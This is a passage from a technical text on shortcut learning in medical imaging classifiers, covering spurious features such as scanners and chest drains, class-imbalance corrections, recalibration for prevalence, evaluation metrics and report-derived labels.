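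Counting identifies possible shortcuts but doesn't show which ones a network will use. Won, De Neve and colleagues (2025) examined this in *SpurBreast*, using breast MRI scans from more than 900 patients with cancer, which they divided into slices with and without a tumour. For each experiment, they chose one feature and made it match the label perfectly in the training and validation images. In the experiment on magnetic field strength, every slice with a tumour came from a 1.5-tesla scanner and every slice without one came from a 3-tesla scanner. The test images came from randomly chosen patients, for whom the perfect match did not hold. The table gives the accuracy of a ResNet-50, a common convolutional network.

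| Feature matched to the label | Validation accuracy | Test accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None (400 training patients) | 75% | 77% |
| Ethnicity | 85% | 72% |
| Menopausal status | 85% | 71% |
| Type of surgery | 70% | 74% |
| Field strength | 99% | 52% |
| Vertical orientation | 100% | 52% |

The network hardly used the type of surgery and made some use of ethnicity and menopausal status, although all three matched the label as perfectly as the other features did. When the matching feature was field strength or orientation, the network learned little else. Won and colleagues repeated those two experiments ten times with different patients and got the same pattern each time. A vision transformer, a newer type of network, also failed. The orientation feature recorded whether somebody had flipped the image while preparing the data, so the things to count also include a developer's own processing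 steps.

### Predicting the source from the image

A hospital with a higher rate of disease is a problem only if the network can distinguish its images from those of other hospitals. A developer can test this by training a network on the same images, labelled by hospital instead of disease.

Networks trained to identify an image's source almost always succeed. Zech and colleagues' network correctly identified the source of 99.95% of NIH images, 99.98% of Mount Sinai images and 96% of Indiana images. Another network separated inpatient from emergency X-rays at Mount Sinai with no errors on 6,254 test images. Badgeley and colleagues identified the scanner model from hip X-rays with an AUROC of 1.00. When they grouped the X-rays by similarity, without using labels, the scanner was the largest source of variation.

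Laterality markers particularly helped Zech and colleagues' network identify the hospital, but it could still have done so without them. When they divided the network's last layer into 49 regions, an average of 36 were each enough to identify an NIH image with at least 95% certainty. Each of those regions receives information from a large part of the image, so a cleaner test is to crop the network's input. Compton, Zhang and colleagues did this with four public chest X-ray collections in *When More is Less* (2023). Their network needed only a square of 8 by 8 pixels at the centre of the X-ray, about a thousandth of its area, to separate MIMIC-CXR and CheXpert images from ChestX-ray14 and PadChest images 99.6% of the time, and to identify the correct collection out of the four 73% of the time. A square that small contains no lettering and hardly any anatomy, so the network must have used something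 like noise, contrast or compression.

Because the source is nearly always recognisable, successfully predicting it reveals little by itself. Recognising a scanner helps to predict the disease only if the proportion of diseased patients differs between scanners, so the developer has to read the result alongside the counts. A failed prediction is reassuring about the sources tested, though a larger network or sharper images might still make the prediction possible.

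A related check is to train a model to predict something the image should not reveal. Hill, Koback and Schilling (2024), in *The risk of shortcutting in deep learning algorithms for medical imaging research*, trained ResNet18, a small convolutional network, to predict from knee X-rays whether patients avoided refried beans or beer. Dartmouth Health, which led the study, describes the accuracy as surprising. Hill told Healthcare in Europe that the algorithm could also learn the year an X-ray was taken.

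A developer can repeat this test with any recorded fact that has no plausible effect on the image. If a model can predict the fact, the images contain clues to the patient's identity, habits or hospital, and a good score is weak evidence of a medical discovery. The test doesn't show which clue the model used. The fact may also be indirectly related to the image, since beer drinking, for example, probably varies with sex and body weight, and both affect how a knee looks.

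Zhang, Griner and colleagues (2023), in *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts*, developed a narrower check that does identify the clue. They took 46,894 chest X-rays labelled as normal, split them randomly into two halves and changed the contrast of one half. A network trained to tell the halves apart could succeed only by measuring contrast. They trained a second network in the same way for sharpness.

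COVID-19 itself could change the contrast of the lungs, which might cause a false alarm. Zhang and colleagues therefore tested both networks on images from Henry Ford Health, where patients with and without COVID-19 had attended the same hospitals in the same months. Both networks passed the test by scoring near 0.5 on the original images and near 1 after the researchers altered the contrast or sharpness of one class.

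On COVIDx, a public collection assembled by computer scientists, the sharpness network separated COVID-19 images from the others with an AUROC of 0.84, and the contrast network with 0.81, although neither had been trained on the disease. On three collections assembled by medical professionals, their AUROCs were between 0.45 and 0.56. This difference affected how well classifiers worked on other collections. One trained on COVIDx scored 1.00 on COVIDx test images but 0.57 to 0.61 on the three clinical collections, while one trained on the Henry Ford images scored 0.78 on its own test set and 0.75 to 0.79 elsewhere.

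DeGrave and colleagues had taken the positive images for Dataset II from one of the three clean collections, the Spanish one, and combined them with negative images from PadChest. Zhang and colleagues instead used negative images from the Spanish collection itself. The same X-rays can therefore be safe or unsafe training data depending on what a developer combines them with. A clean result covers only contrast and sharpness, so a collection could pass and still contain markers, drains or differences in posture.

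### Covering the diagnostic region

If a network can predict lung disease from an X-ray with the lungs blacked out, the rest of the image must contain information about the diagnosis. Sourget, Hestbek-Møller and colleagues (2024), in *Mask of truth*, tested this on 93,203 images from PadChest and five findings, including pneumonia and pleural effusion (fluid around the lungs). They trained separate networks on full images, on images without the lungs and on images with only the lungs. They removed the lungs either along their outline or by blacking out a whole rectangle around them. Unlike the outline, the rectangle hides the shape of the lungs, which some diseases change.

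Even with the rectangle blacked out, the AUROC was at least 0.85 for effusion and at least 0.74 for pneumonia. A radiology resident with five years of experience did far worse, finding only 2 of 35 cases of disease among the images without lungs. Both were in images where the researchers had removed just the outline. One of those patients had an enlarged heart, which was still visible.

The network trained on full images behaved similarly. For effusion, it scored 0.86 when the lungs were missing and 0.47 when only the lungs remained. The score rose to 0.91 when it received the whole rectangle, which also includes the heart and the edges of the lungs, so the 0.47 does not prove that it ignored the chest. Fluid collects at the edges of the lungs, and a computer-drawn lung outline may exclude the fluid.

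This check shows that a shortcut is available somewhere outside the covered region but does not identify it. The shortcut could be a marker, a pacemaker, a pattern of noise, or signs of the patient's age and build. The check also does not show that a network trained on full images would rely on that information when the lungs are also visible, although the 0.86 for effusion suggests that this one did.

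A good result can also be misleading, because covering the diagnostic region cannot reveal a shortcut that lies inside it. Sourget and colleagues repeated the experiment with 1,345 photographs of the back of the eye, some from patients with glaucoma, which doctors recognise from the optic disc, where the nerve leaves the eye. With the disc covered, the AUROC was 0.58 or 0.44, depending on the shape of the cover. Both values are close to chance, so there was apparently no strong shortcut outside the disc. But when they enlarged the visible area around the disc in only one class of images, a network trained on discs alone reached an AUROC of 1.0 at the smallest enlargement. The network was evidently sensitive to the size of the disc, which is not a sign of glaucoma by itself. Doctors look at the size of the hollow at the disc's centre relative to the whole disc.

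### Looking at the images

Zech and colleagues discovered why the two departments at Mount Sinai were so easy to tell apart only after their experiments, through a manual review of the images. The inpatient wards used Konica Minolta machines and the emergency department used Fujifilm ones. The archive held the Fujifilm images with inverted colours, so air appeared white instead of black, and with distinctive lettering. Anyone who had opened a few images from each department beforehand would have noticed these differences.

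The sample should include images from every combination of source and label, because a random sample from the whole dataset may contain very few diseased patients. If an artefact appears in 5% of a group's images, a random sample of 60 from that group has a 95% chance of including at least one example. If it appears in 1%, the same chance requires about 300 images. Software can do some of this checking. *A Pipeline for Automated Quality Control of Chest Radiographs* (AIX-COVNET Collaboration, 2025) describes a set of tools developed and tested with data from 39 centres in seven countries.

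Averaging is another way to examine many images at once. DeGrave and colleagues calculated the mean brightness of every pixel across each of their four collections. Anatomy blurs in the average, but anything that always appears in the same place remains visible. The averages differed in the position of the laterality markers and in the brightness of the image borders. This method would miss a marker whose position varies from image to image.

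A network can use image differences that people cannot see. Won and colleagues show examples from 1.5-tesla and 3-tesla scanners that they describe as visually indistinguishable, yet the difference in field strength reduced their networks' performance to chance. The radiology resident's results also support this. Visual inspection is best at finding devices, lettering, inverted colours and bad crops. To find the rest, a developer needs the scanner records or a network trained to predict each image's source.

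### Why adding a second hospital can lower performance

A developer who finds that one hospital's data are unrepresentative may want to add another's. Compton and colleagues tested this with every pair of the four chest collections and nine labels. They trained a DenseNet-121 on one collection, then on that collection plus a second, and tested both versions on images from both hospitals. They scored each version by its lowest accuracy in any of four groups: diseased and disease-free images from each hospital. Adding the second collection lowered this score in 47 of 108 comparisons, even though testing on images from the second hospital should have favoured the larger training set.

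They argue that pooling the collections creates a spurious correlation that neither contains alone. Pneumothorax appears in 9.25% of CheXpert images and 0.31% of PadChest images, so a network trained on both can start from odds of pneumothorax about 33 times as high for a CheXpert image as for a PadChest one. The hospital's noise and contrast then affect the prediction as the chest drain did. If evidence from the lungs multiplies the odds by ten, the resulting probability is about 50% for an image that looks like CheXpert and 3% for one that looks like PadChest.

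If the network uses the hospital to predict disease, it should improve on the aligned cases (diseased images from the high-prevalence hospital and disease-free images from the other) and get worse on the misaligned ones. Compton and colleagues found this pattern in 37 of the 47 comparisons in which performance fell. For most diseases, performance also fell more when the disease was much less common at the added hospital than at the original one.

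Their measure makes the problem look large. Accuracy within a group depends on the threshold, and the lowest accuracies were poor throughout (the median for pneumonia was 0.16), so setting a separate threshold for each hospital might recover some of the loss. Zech and colleagues' results in Indiana favoured pooling more. Their network trained on both Mount Sinai and NIH images had an AUROC of 0.82 there, against 0.76 and 0.73 for networks trained on images from only one of the two, although the confidence intervals overlap. Pooling can therefore help a network rank patients at a new hospital, but it can also make performance at the original hospitals look much better than it is.

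Compton and colleagues also discarded disease-free images from the lower-prevalence hospital until both hospitals had the same prevalence. This improved the result in 45 of the 47 cases where pooling had done harm, but only 33 of those ended up better than training on one hospital alone. It worsened the result in 26 of the 61 cases where pooling had helped, probably because it discarded useful images. Unequal prevalence is therefore a reason to train on one hospital, on the pooled data and on the equalised data, and to compare the results group by group.

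### Shortcuts that also work at the external hospital

External validation revealed the COVID-19 classifiers' shortcuts because most of them, such as the style of a marker, were specific to one collection. Other shortcuts, such as chest drains, can also work at a new hospital, and DeGrave and colleagues warn that these can inflate external results. Hospitals everywhere tend to X-ray the sickest patients in bed, with the beam passing from front to back, and patients who can stand from back to front. Suppose that at both the original and the external hospital, 60% of patients with pneumonia and 20% of the others have their X-ray in bed. A network that recognises only the direction of the beam will have an AUROC of 0.70 at both hospitals, so the external test will not reveal the shortcut.

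DeGrave and colleagues found evidence that such shortcuts were available to their own models. Networks trained to recognise the patient's sex or the direction of the beam remained accurate on images from the other dataset, and the difference in patient positioning between positive and negative images appeared in both datasets. They conclude that real signs of COVID-19 accounted for only a minority of the models' original performance, because half of it had disappeared on external images and some of the rest could come from these shortcuts. This conclusion goes somewhat beyond their measurements, which show that the shortcuts would work at the new hospitals but not how much of the remaining performance depended on them.

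Zech and colleagues note that external results can be better or worse than internal ones because the two hospitals selected or labelled their patients differently, so a drop in performance is not conclusive either. For instance, a network trained on every available image, with unreliable labels, may do better on an external set from which a physician has removed the doubtful cases.

The external images should therefore be counted in the same way as the training images. If patients with pneumonia are more likely to be X-rayed in bed at both hospitals, the external test won't show whether the classifier relies on that association, however many patients it includes. A test at a hospital where the association is absent or reversed would show this, as would a comparison restricted to patients X-rayed in the same position.

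## Training and setting thresholds when the disease is rare

A dataset with few diseased patients has even fewer whose images contradict a shortcut, so shortcuts are harder to avoid when the disease is rare. Developers use the word "imbalance" for three different problems:

- Class imbalance is a shortage of diseased examples in the training data. Only about one in 250 of the PadChest images that Pedersen and colleagues used shows a pneumothorax.
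- Imbalance between subgroups is a shortage of one kind of example within a class. In the invented hospital with 500 pneumothorax images, 400 contained a drain and 100 did not.
- Prevalence shift is a difference in prevalence between the training data and the place of use. It arises if a developer trains a classifier on CheXpert, where 9.2% of training studies are positive for pneumothorax, and a hospital uses it on patients of whom 0.4% have one.

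Fixing one of these problems can leave another unchanged or cause a new one. Suppose the developer of the invented dataset repeats the 500 pneumothorax images until there are 9,500, to match the number of disease-free images. The classes are now the same size, but four in five pneumothorax images still contain a drain. The training prevalence is also now 50%, so there will be a prevalence shift at every hospital that uses the classifier, including the one that supplied the images.

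### Why a rare disease is hard to learn

If 100 of 10,000 training images show the disease and each batch has 16 images, only about 15% of batches will include one that shows it. For the rest, the training program adjusts the weights without any example of the disease.

Much of the early training only teaches the network how rare the disease is. An untrained network outputs roughly 0.5 for every image. The 9,900 disease-free images push this output down with a strength of 9,900 × 0.5 = 4,950, and the 100 diseased ones push it up with a strength of 100 × 0.5 = 50. The output falls until it reaches 0.01, where both sides push with a strength of 99. This cuts the average penalty from 0.69 to 0.06 before the network has used anything in the images. An image then needs evidence that multiplies the odds of disease by 99 to reach a score of 0.5. Low scores are correct for a rare disease, but a developer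 who leaves the threshold at 0.5 may get a classifier that flags nobody.

When a disease is rare, the training set also has fewer images that could correct a shortcut. If 80 of the 100 diseased patients have a drain, the network must find the disease without one in the other 20 images. If the disease were ten times rarer, there would be only two such images. A large network can memorise two images by some incidental detail, such as the shape of a rib, without learning anything about the lungs.

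### When one hospital supplies more of the cases

Developers who have too few cases at one hospital often add cases from another. Gautam, Höhne and colleagues (2022), in *Demonstrating the Risk of Imbalanced Datasets in Chest X-Ray Image-Based Diagnostics*, tested what happens when the classes are equal overall but not within each hospital. They built 11 training sets from ChestX-ray14 and CheXpert, each with 1,099 pneumonia images and 1,099 others. In the first set, all the pneumonia images came from ChestX-ray14 and all the others from CheXpert. They changed these proportions by 10 percentage points from each set to the next, so that the sources were reversed in the last set.

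At both extremes, the network was almost 100% accurate on test images arranged like its training images and almost 0% accurate on the opposite arrangement. It scored 50% on an even mix, which is chance, so it had learned to identify the hospital rather than the disease. The network trained on an even mix did best on the even test but was only 63.9% accurate. Zech and colleagues had found a similar pattern when they varied pneumonia prevalence between two hospitals.

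Gautam and colleagues also examined which parts of the images their networks used. The networks classify an X-ray by comparing it with ten stored image patches per class, called prototypes. Prototypical relevance propagation traces each similarity score back through the layers to the pixels that produced it. With an even split between the hospitals, the highlighted areas were mostly in the centre of the chest. At 60:40, the prototypes already responded to text in the images, and at 90:10, one "no pneumonia" prototype responded to several kinds of CheXpert lettering.

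The result at 60:40 is less surprising given that a rule that recognises only the hospital is right 60% of the time on that training set, while the best network without this clue reached 63.9%. A weak clue can therefore be almost as useful as everything the network can learn about a disease that is hard to see. The effect was less severe when the team repeated the experiment with normal and abnormal X-rays, an easier task on which the best accuracy was 73.0%.

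The paper's conclusion that networks act as hospital detectors "even with a slight imbalance" is too strong, because the near-total failure occurred only when the imbalance was extreme. The maps also don't show that removing the text would solve the problem, since a network can recognise a collection from a few pixels without lettering. Training on an even split between hospitals did not remove other shortcuts, as a "no pneumonia" prototype in that network responded to chest tubes.

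### Giving the rare class more weight

*MONICA* (2024) is a software collection for comparing more than 30 remedies for class imbalance on medical images. Many are variations on resampling, weighting the penalty, focusing on difficult images, or separating the base rate from the evidence.

Resampling changes how often each image appears in training. Undersampling discards disease-free images, and oversampling repeats diseased ones. Oversampling is easy to add to any training program and puts diseased images in nearly every batch, while undersampling makes training faster. Both work badly when the disease is very rare. *A Tale of Two Classes* (2025) compared them on photographs of plants, insects and animals in which the rare class made up 5% or 1% of the images. At 1%, undersampling left 188 to 249 training images, and oversampling repeated a few images so often that the network probably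 memorised them. Both did worse than weighting the penalty.

A method called SMOTE creates new examples instead of repeating old ones. It takes a diseased case x and a similar diseased case x′, and picks a random point between them:

x_new = x + u(x′ − x), with u between 0 and 1

This suits tables of measurements better than X-rays, because a blend of two X-rays looks like a double exposure.

Weighting keeps every image and multiplies the penalty for diseased ones by w:

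L = −[ w y log p + (1 − y) log(1 − p) ]

A common choice is inverse-frequency weighting, which *Learning under Localized Minority Imbalance* (2026) gives as N/(2n₊) for the rare class and N/(2n₋) for the common one, where N is the number of images and n₊ and n₋ are the class sizes. For 100 diseased images among 10,000, the weights are 50 and 0.505, so each diseased image counts 99 times as much in the loss as an image without the disease. The few batches that contain a diseased image can therefore change the model's parameters sharply, which can make training unstable.

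Class-balanced loss weights the classes less unequally. It replaces the number of images in a class, n, with an effective number, (1 − βⁿ)/(1 − β), on the assumption that each further image adds less new information. With β = 0.999, the 100 diseased images count as 95 and the 9,900 disease-free ones as 1,000, so the ratio of the weights falls from 99 to about 10.5.

Focal loss reduces the penalty for images that the network already classifies well. Let p_t be the probability that it gives to the correct answer:

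L = −α (1 − p_t)^γ log p_t

Under focal loss with the usual γ of 2, a disease-free image that scores 0.01 keeps only a ten-thousandth of its penalty, while a diseased image with the same score keeps 98%. This stops thousands of easy healthy images from dominating training and focuses it on cases such as the untreated pneumothoraces missed by a classifier that relies on chest drains. But mislabelled images also look difficult, so focal loss emphasises them too. The usual α of 0.25 gives the rare class less weight than the common one, so developers should tune it.

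Asymmetric loss is a version of focal loss for images with several findings. It reduces the penalty more for absent findings than for present ones. *Med-AR* (2026) uses an exponent of 4 for absent findings and 1 for present ones, and ignores absent findings that score below 0.05.

Logit adjustment, which *Improved Balanced Classification with Theoretically Grounded Loss Functions* (2025) groups with modified losses, adds the base rate to the network's output z before converting it to a probability:

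log( p/(1 − p) ) = z + log( π/(1 − π) )

Here π is the training prevalence. The network starts from the correct base rate, and z has to represent only the evidence in the image. A hospital can later replace π with its own prevalence without retraining. For a single disease, the gain in learning may be small, because an ordinary network's last layer already contains an adjustable constant that training can fit to the base rate.

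None of these remedies separates the drain from the disease if the developer applies it only by class. When the invented dataset has equal classes, drains appear in 7,600 pneumothorax images and 190 disease-free images, so a drain alone implies a 98% probability of pneumothorax, up from 68%.

### Correcting scores for the hospital's prevalence

Weighting changes the meaning of the scores by a predictable amount. Take a group of images that the network cannot tell apart, a share q of which show the disease. The network gives them all the same output p, with an average penalty of

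−[ w q log p + (1 − q) log(1 − p) ]

This is smallest when

p/(1 − p) = w × q/(1 − q)

Weighting diseased images by w therefore multiplies the predicted odds of disease by w. In a real network the factor is only about w, because the network never fits its data exactly. Repeating each diseased image w times has the same effect, as does keeping only one in w of the disease-free images.

Kina and Petersen give the formula for converting a score r from the training prevalence π to another prevalence π*:

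r′ = (π*/π) r / [ (π*/π) r + ((1 − π*)/(1 − π)) (1 − r) ]

Suppose a developer trains a classifier on equal numbers of diseased and disease-free images, and it gives a patient a score of 0.9. At a hospital where 1% of patients have the disease, diseased cases are 0.02 times as common as in the training set (1% versus 50%), and disease-free cases are 1.98 times as common (99% versus 50%). Multiplying the scores by these ratios gives 0.02 × 0.9 = 0.018 for disease and 1.98 × 0.1 = 0.198 for no disease. The corrected probability of disease is 0.018/(0.018 + 0.198), or about 8%.

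The formula requires scores that were calibrated at the training prevalence. It also assumes that diseased images look the same in both places, that disease-free images do too, and that only their proportions differ. That assumption is doubtful if a developer trains the model on hospital patients with chest drains and a clinic uses it on people who walk in with a cough. The formula would lower the odds for all the clinic's patients by the same factor, although the untreated patients need a different correction.

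In *Deployment of Image Analysis Algorithms under Prevalence Shifts*, Godau, Kalinowski and colleagues (2023) measured the effects of not correcting for a shift in prevalence. They trained networks on 30 medical image tasks and sampled test sets in which the most common class was up to ten times as frequent as the rarest. Calibration worsened as the prevalence moved away from that of the balanced development set, and thresholds tuned on that set were no longer the best. The F1 score, which combines sensitivity and positive predictive value, changed by as much as 0.46 between the development and deployment images.

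Temperature scaling, a popular method, did not fix the calibration, because it divides every log odds value by the same number, whereas a change in prevalence adds a constant. Godau and colleagues instead added a constant and reweighted the calibration data to the expected prevalence. Calibration error then stayed close to zero, and the decisions contained 25% fewer errors on average. The method needs an estimate of the new prevalence but no labelled images from the new hospital, and it still worked when the estimate was slightly wrong. However, the researchers created the shift by resampling, so diseased images looked the same before and after it, which may not be true at a real hospital. Of 53 published studies that used the same datasets, only one mentioned recalibration.

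### Thresholds and false alarms

Even a classifier that performs equally well everywhere gives many more false alarms where the disease is rare. With prevalence π, the positive predictive value is

PPV = sensitivity × π / [ sensitivity × π + (1 − specificity) × (1 − π) ]

The table shows 10,000 patients and a classifier with 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity.

| Prevalence | Diseased patients flagged | Healthy patients flagged | Positive predictive value |
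| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10% | 900 | 900 | 50% |
| 1% | 90 | 990 | 8.3% |
| 0.4% | 36 | 996 | 3.5% |

At a prevalence of 0.4%, about that of pneumothorax in PadChest, a radiologist would open 28 flagged images for every one with the disease. To bring the positive predictive value back to 50% at the same sensitivity, the specificity would have to rise to 99.6%.

A hospital can choose a threshold by deciding how many false alarms it will accept. Van den Goorbergh, van Smeden and colleagues explain in *The harm of class imbalance corrections for risk prediction models* (2022) that a threshold of 10% means accepting up to nine unnecessary interventions for each necessary one. This works only if a score of 10% corresponds to a 10% risk. If a model is trained on equal numbers of patients with and without the disease, then at a hospital with 1% prevalence, a patient's risk reaches 10% only at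 an uncorrected score of 0.92. A threshold of 0.5 would flag everyone with a risk of 1% or more.

AUROC hides this problem because it compares cases in pairs and so does not change with prevalence. All three rows of the table could have the same AUROC.

### Precision-recall curves

The usual alternative is the precision-recall curve, which plots positive predictive value (precision) against sensitivity (recall) as the threshold changes. Researchers often summarise it by the area under it (AUPRC) or by the closely related average precision. In *CXR-LT 2026 Challenge*, Dong, Lin and colleagues (2026) rank competing chest X-ray classifiers this way because they consider AUROC misleading when most images are negative.

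McDermott, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance*, object to this reasoning. They prove that

AUROC = 1 − E[ FPR(t) ]

AUPRC = 1 − (1 − π) E[ FPR(t) / P(score > t) ]

where t is the score of a random diseased case and FPR(t) is the share of disease-free cases that score above it. The AUPRC divides by the share of all cases above the threshold, which is small near the top of the ranking. A mistake there therefore counts for much more than one further down.

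If a classifier ranks 100 images and the only two diseased ones come 2nd and 50th, its AUROC is 0.75 and its average precision is 0.27. Moving either diseased image up one place raises the AUROC to 0.755. But average precision rises to 0.52 when the higher one moves from 2nd to 1st, and stays at 0.27 when the other moves from 50th to 49th.

Selecting models by average precision, an estimate of AUPRC, could favour the wrong patients. McDermott and colleagues simulated two groups with prevalences of 5% and 1%, and repeatedly chose the best of 15 small random changes to the ranking. When they chose by AUPRC, the ranking improved within the 5% group and got worse within the 1% group. When they chose by AUROC, it improved in both. The effect was milder in four real datasets, none of which contained images. In the invented X-ray dataset, however, the gap in prevalence is much larger, with 68% among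 images with a drain and 1% among the others. A developer who selects by average precision may therefore choose models that rank better among patients whom doctors have already treated.

McDermott and colleagues recommend AUROC for comparing models when their use is undecided or when missing a disease does serious harm, as in cancer screening. They prefer AUPRC when false alarms are expensive and fairness between groups isn't a concern. They found 424 papers claiming that AUPRC is better for imbalanced data, and 167 of them cited nothing in support.

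Their argument is about choosing between models, and they accept that the precision-recall curve can be a good way to communicate performance. A hospital deciding whether to use a classifier needs to know what proportion of its alarms will be false, which the curve shows and the AUROC does not. But the curve applies only at the test set's prevalence. The predictive value at the intended threshold, recalculated for the hospital's own prevalence, is more useful than the area under either curve.

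### Whether imbalance corrections do harm

Van den Goorbergh and colleagues argue that class imbalance is not a problem in itself. They trained logistic regression models, which add up weighted measurements, to predict ovarian cancer in 3,369 women, 20% of whom had a malignant tumour. Correcting the imbalance with undersampling, oversampling or SMOTE left the AUROC at 0.79 to 0.80, the same as without correction, but made the predicted risks much too high.

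At a threshold of 0.5, the uncorrected models found about 30% of the cancers, with 96% specificity, while the corrected models found about 70% to 75%, with about 75% specificity. The uncorrected models achieved about the same sensitivity and specificity as the corrected ones when the researchers lowered their threshold to 0.19, the proportion of cancers in the training data. In simulations with 1% prevalence, the corrected models overestimated the log odds by 4.5 or more. This agrees with the theory above, because multiplying the odds by 99 adds 4.6 to the log odds. Recalibration almost always removed the error.

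Later studies extend this result to other kinds of model. *Tipping the Balance* (2026) reports that when Carriero and colleagues simulated several machine-learning methods, models without correction were always calibrated as well as corrected ones or better. *The Hidden Cost of Resampling* (2026) found the same kind of damage in models built from decision trees, and more oversampling made it worse. The prevalence formula repaired the damage from undersampling but not from SMOTE, because SMOTE changes what the rare class looks like as well as how common it is.

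None of this settles the question for image classifiers. Logistic regression is given its measurements, but a network must learn what a collapsed lung looks like, and seeing more diseased images per batch might help it learn. *DAL* (2026) cites a systematic study in which losses designed for imbalance consistently beat ordinary cross-entropy on medical tasks.

*Loss Design and Architecture Selection for Long-Tailed Multi-Label Chest X-Ray Classification* (Sulake, 2026) compared losses on about 143,000 PadChest images with 30 labels. The best was LDAM-DRW, which uses a wider margin for rarer findings and adds class weights after 60% of training. With the same ResNet-50 network, it raised the mean average precision over all findings (mAP) from 0.325 to 0.424. The AUROC rose only from 0.841 to 0.844, and the F1 score fell from 0.322 to 0.268. The improvement therefore probably came from the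 top of the rankings, where average precision is most sensitive.

Sulake's column of calibration errors probably shows one minus the error, as the tables in Dong and colleagues' paper do. He lists 0.89 for ordinary cross-entropy and 0.95 for a network that, by his account, gave most findings a probability near zero. Most findings were absent, so that network's error should be small. If the column is inverted, LDAM-DRW raised the calibration error from 0.11 to 0.44, which is the kind of harm that van den Goorbergh and colleagues describe.

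The network with the near-zero outputs used asymmetric loss and reached an mAP of only 0.067. Sulake blames settings that suppressed learning from the positive labels, but his exponent for those labels was 0, which leaves their penalty unchanged. Other teams used asymmetric loss successfully on the same data, so the problem is more likely to be in this training run than in the method.

A developer can reasonably try these corrections and keep one that improves the ranking of held-out images. The developer then needs to recalibrate the scores on images with the disease's natural prevalence, because focal loss and LDAM distort high and low scores by different amounts, which the simple formula does not correct.

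### Rare findings in the CXR-LT challenges

The CXR-LT competitions, held in 2023, 2024 and 2026, test classifiers on chest X-ray findings that range from common to very rare. The 2024 edition had 45 findings. *CXR-LT 2024* (2025) describes one task with a large test set and unreliable labels, and another with a small test set labelled by hand. For 2026, the organisers supplied 142,928 PadChest images with labels taken from reports, and tested classifiers for 30 findings on 1,400 images whose labels radiologists had reviewed.

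The winning entry had an mAP of 0.585 and an AUROC of 0.926, but its average sensitivity at the fixed threshold was only 30%. The third-placed entry had a lower AUROC, 0.883, but a sensitivity of 51%, so the winner's threshold was probably too high for many findings. The table gives the average precision of the top four entries for selected findings.

| Finding | 1st | 2nd | 3rd | 4th |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
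| Support devices | 0.965 | 0.962 | 0.970 | 0.940 |
| Pleural effusion | 0.820 | 0.823 | 0.751 | 0.785 |
| Nodule | 0.479 | 0.459 | 0.389 | 0.458 |
| Pneumothorax | 0.608 | 0.143 | 0.437 | 0.689 |
| Mass | 0.129 | 0.041 | 0.066 | 0.068 |
| Hydropneumothorax (air and fluid) | 1.000 | 0.013 | 0.003 | 0.167 |

All four entries detected support devices almost perfectly, but their results for pneumothorax (collapsed lung) ranged from poor to moderate. Part of this difference reflects prevalence, because average precision tends to be lower for rarer findings. The difference also fits the earlier evidence that devices are easier to learn than pneumothorax.

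Dong and colleagues conclude that performance falls consistently as findings become rarer, and that reweighting and resampling "remain insufficient". The second-placed entry had an mAP of 0.74 for common findings, 0.49 for medium-frequency ones, 0.46 for rare ones and 0.33 for very rare ones. Some of this fall would occur even if the network recognised every finding equally well, because random guessing scores about 0.10 for a finding with 10% prevalence and 0.001 for one with 0.1%.

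The winner is an exception, scoring 0.83 on very rare findings, but that figure is unreliable. The hydropneumothorax scores look as if they come from a single test image, which the winner ranked 1st, the runner-up about 77th and the fourth-placed entry 6th. One patient can therefore move a finding's score from almost 0 to 1.

We also cannot tell from the competition how much any one remedy helped. *Handling Supervision Scarcity in Chest X-ray Classification* (2026) describes the winning entry, which combined a balanced loss, class weights and extra sampling of rare findings. The winning team also started from a network trained on MIMIC-CXR and averaged several versions of its model. Dong and colleagues list no imbalance loss for the runner-up, which trained separate networks for different X-ray views. Sulake's entry used LDAM-DRW and came fifth. Its mAP fell from about 0.52 on his own validation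 images to 0.395 on the official test. He partly blames calibration and thresholds, but neither affects mAP, which depends only on ranking. The change from labels taken from reports to labels reviewed by radiologists may have contributed to the drop.

A separate task covered six findings for which the teams had no training labels. All three entries that Dong and colleagues describe used models that match images with text, and the best reached a mean average precision of 0.432. That entry's average precision was 0.878 for scoliosis, which appeared in most of the test images, and 0.023 for infarction, which appeared in three.

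## Working with labels taken from reports and few written descriptions

Weighting and resampling can help with a rare disease only if the labels identify the diseased images correctly. In the public X-ray collections, most labels come from software that processed radiologists' reports. Developers are short of four kinds of information about the images:

- Disease labels from experts who looked at the image itself.
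- Labels for drains, pacemakers and other artefacts. ChestX-ray14 came with none, and CheXpert has a single "Support Devices" label for all of them.
- Boxes or outlines that show where the disease lies. *From Clinical Intent to Clinical Model* imitates the usual situation by giving a fracture detector boxes for 425 wrist X-rays and only yes-or-no labels for the other 7,637.
- Image-text pairs. MIMIC-CXR includes the radiologists' reports, but the reports behind ChestX-ray14 are not public.

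Labels are scarce largely because expert time is expensive. Oakden-Rayner (2019), in *Exploring large scale public medical image datasets*, adds that privacy concerns and the commercial value of private collections limit what hospitals and companies share.

### How software turns a report into labels

Irvin and colleagues' labeller for CheXpert works on the "Impression", the part of a report that summarises the main findings. It searches for phrases that radiologists had listed for each of the 14 labels, then uses grammatical rules to classify each mention as positive, negative or uncertain. A label is positive if any mention is positive, uncertain if at least one mention is uncertain and none is positive, and negative if every mention is negative. If the report never mentions a finding, the label stays blank.

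The labeller checks for expressions of doubt before and after it checks for denials, because a rule that treats "exclude" as a denial would otherwise label "cannot exclude pneumothorax" as negative. It labels any mention that matches no rule as positive, so it can mislabel an unusually worded denial as a positive finding.

Two radiologists labelled 1,000 Stanford reports by hand to test this labeller against the older one used for ChestX-ray14. The table gives F1 scores, with the older labeller first.

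| Label | Finding the mention | Recognising a denial | Recognising doubt |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pneumothorax | 0.99 / 1.00 | 0.97 / 0.98 | 0.17 / 0.76 |
| Pneumonia | 0.66 / 0.99 | 0.70 / 0.75 | 0.25 / 0.82 |
| Cardiomegaly (enlarged heart) | 0.65 / 0.97 | 0.00 / 0.91 | 0.21 / 0.73 |
| Support devices | – / 0.93 | – / 0.72 | – |

The comparison favours the newer labeller because its developers wrote the rules for reports from the same hospital. Its low score for denials of support devices matters for work on shortcuts, since an image with no tube could be labelled positive when the report says the tube has been removed. *Artificial intelligence for chest radiography*, a review, says recent language models more accurately recognise phrases such as "removal of a tracheal tube" as negations.

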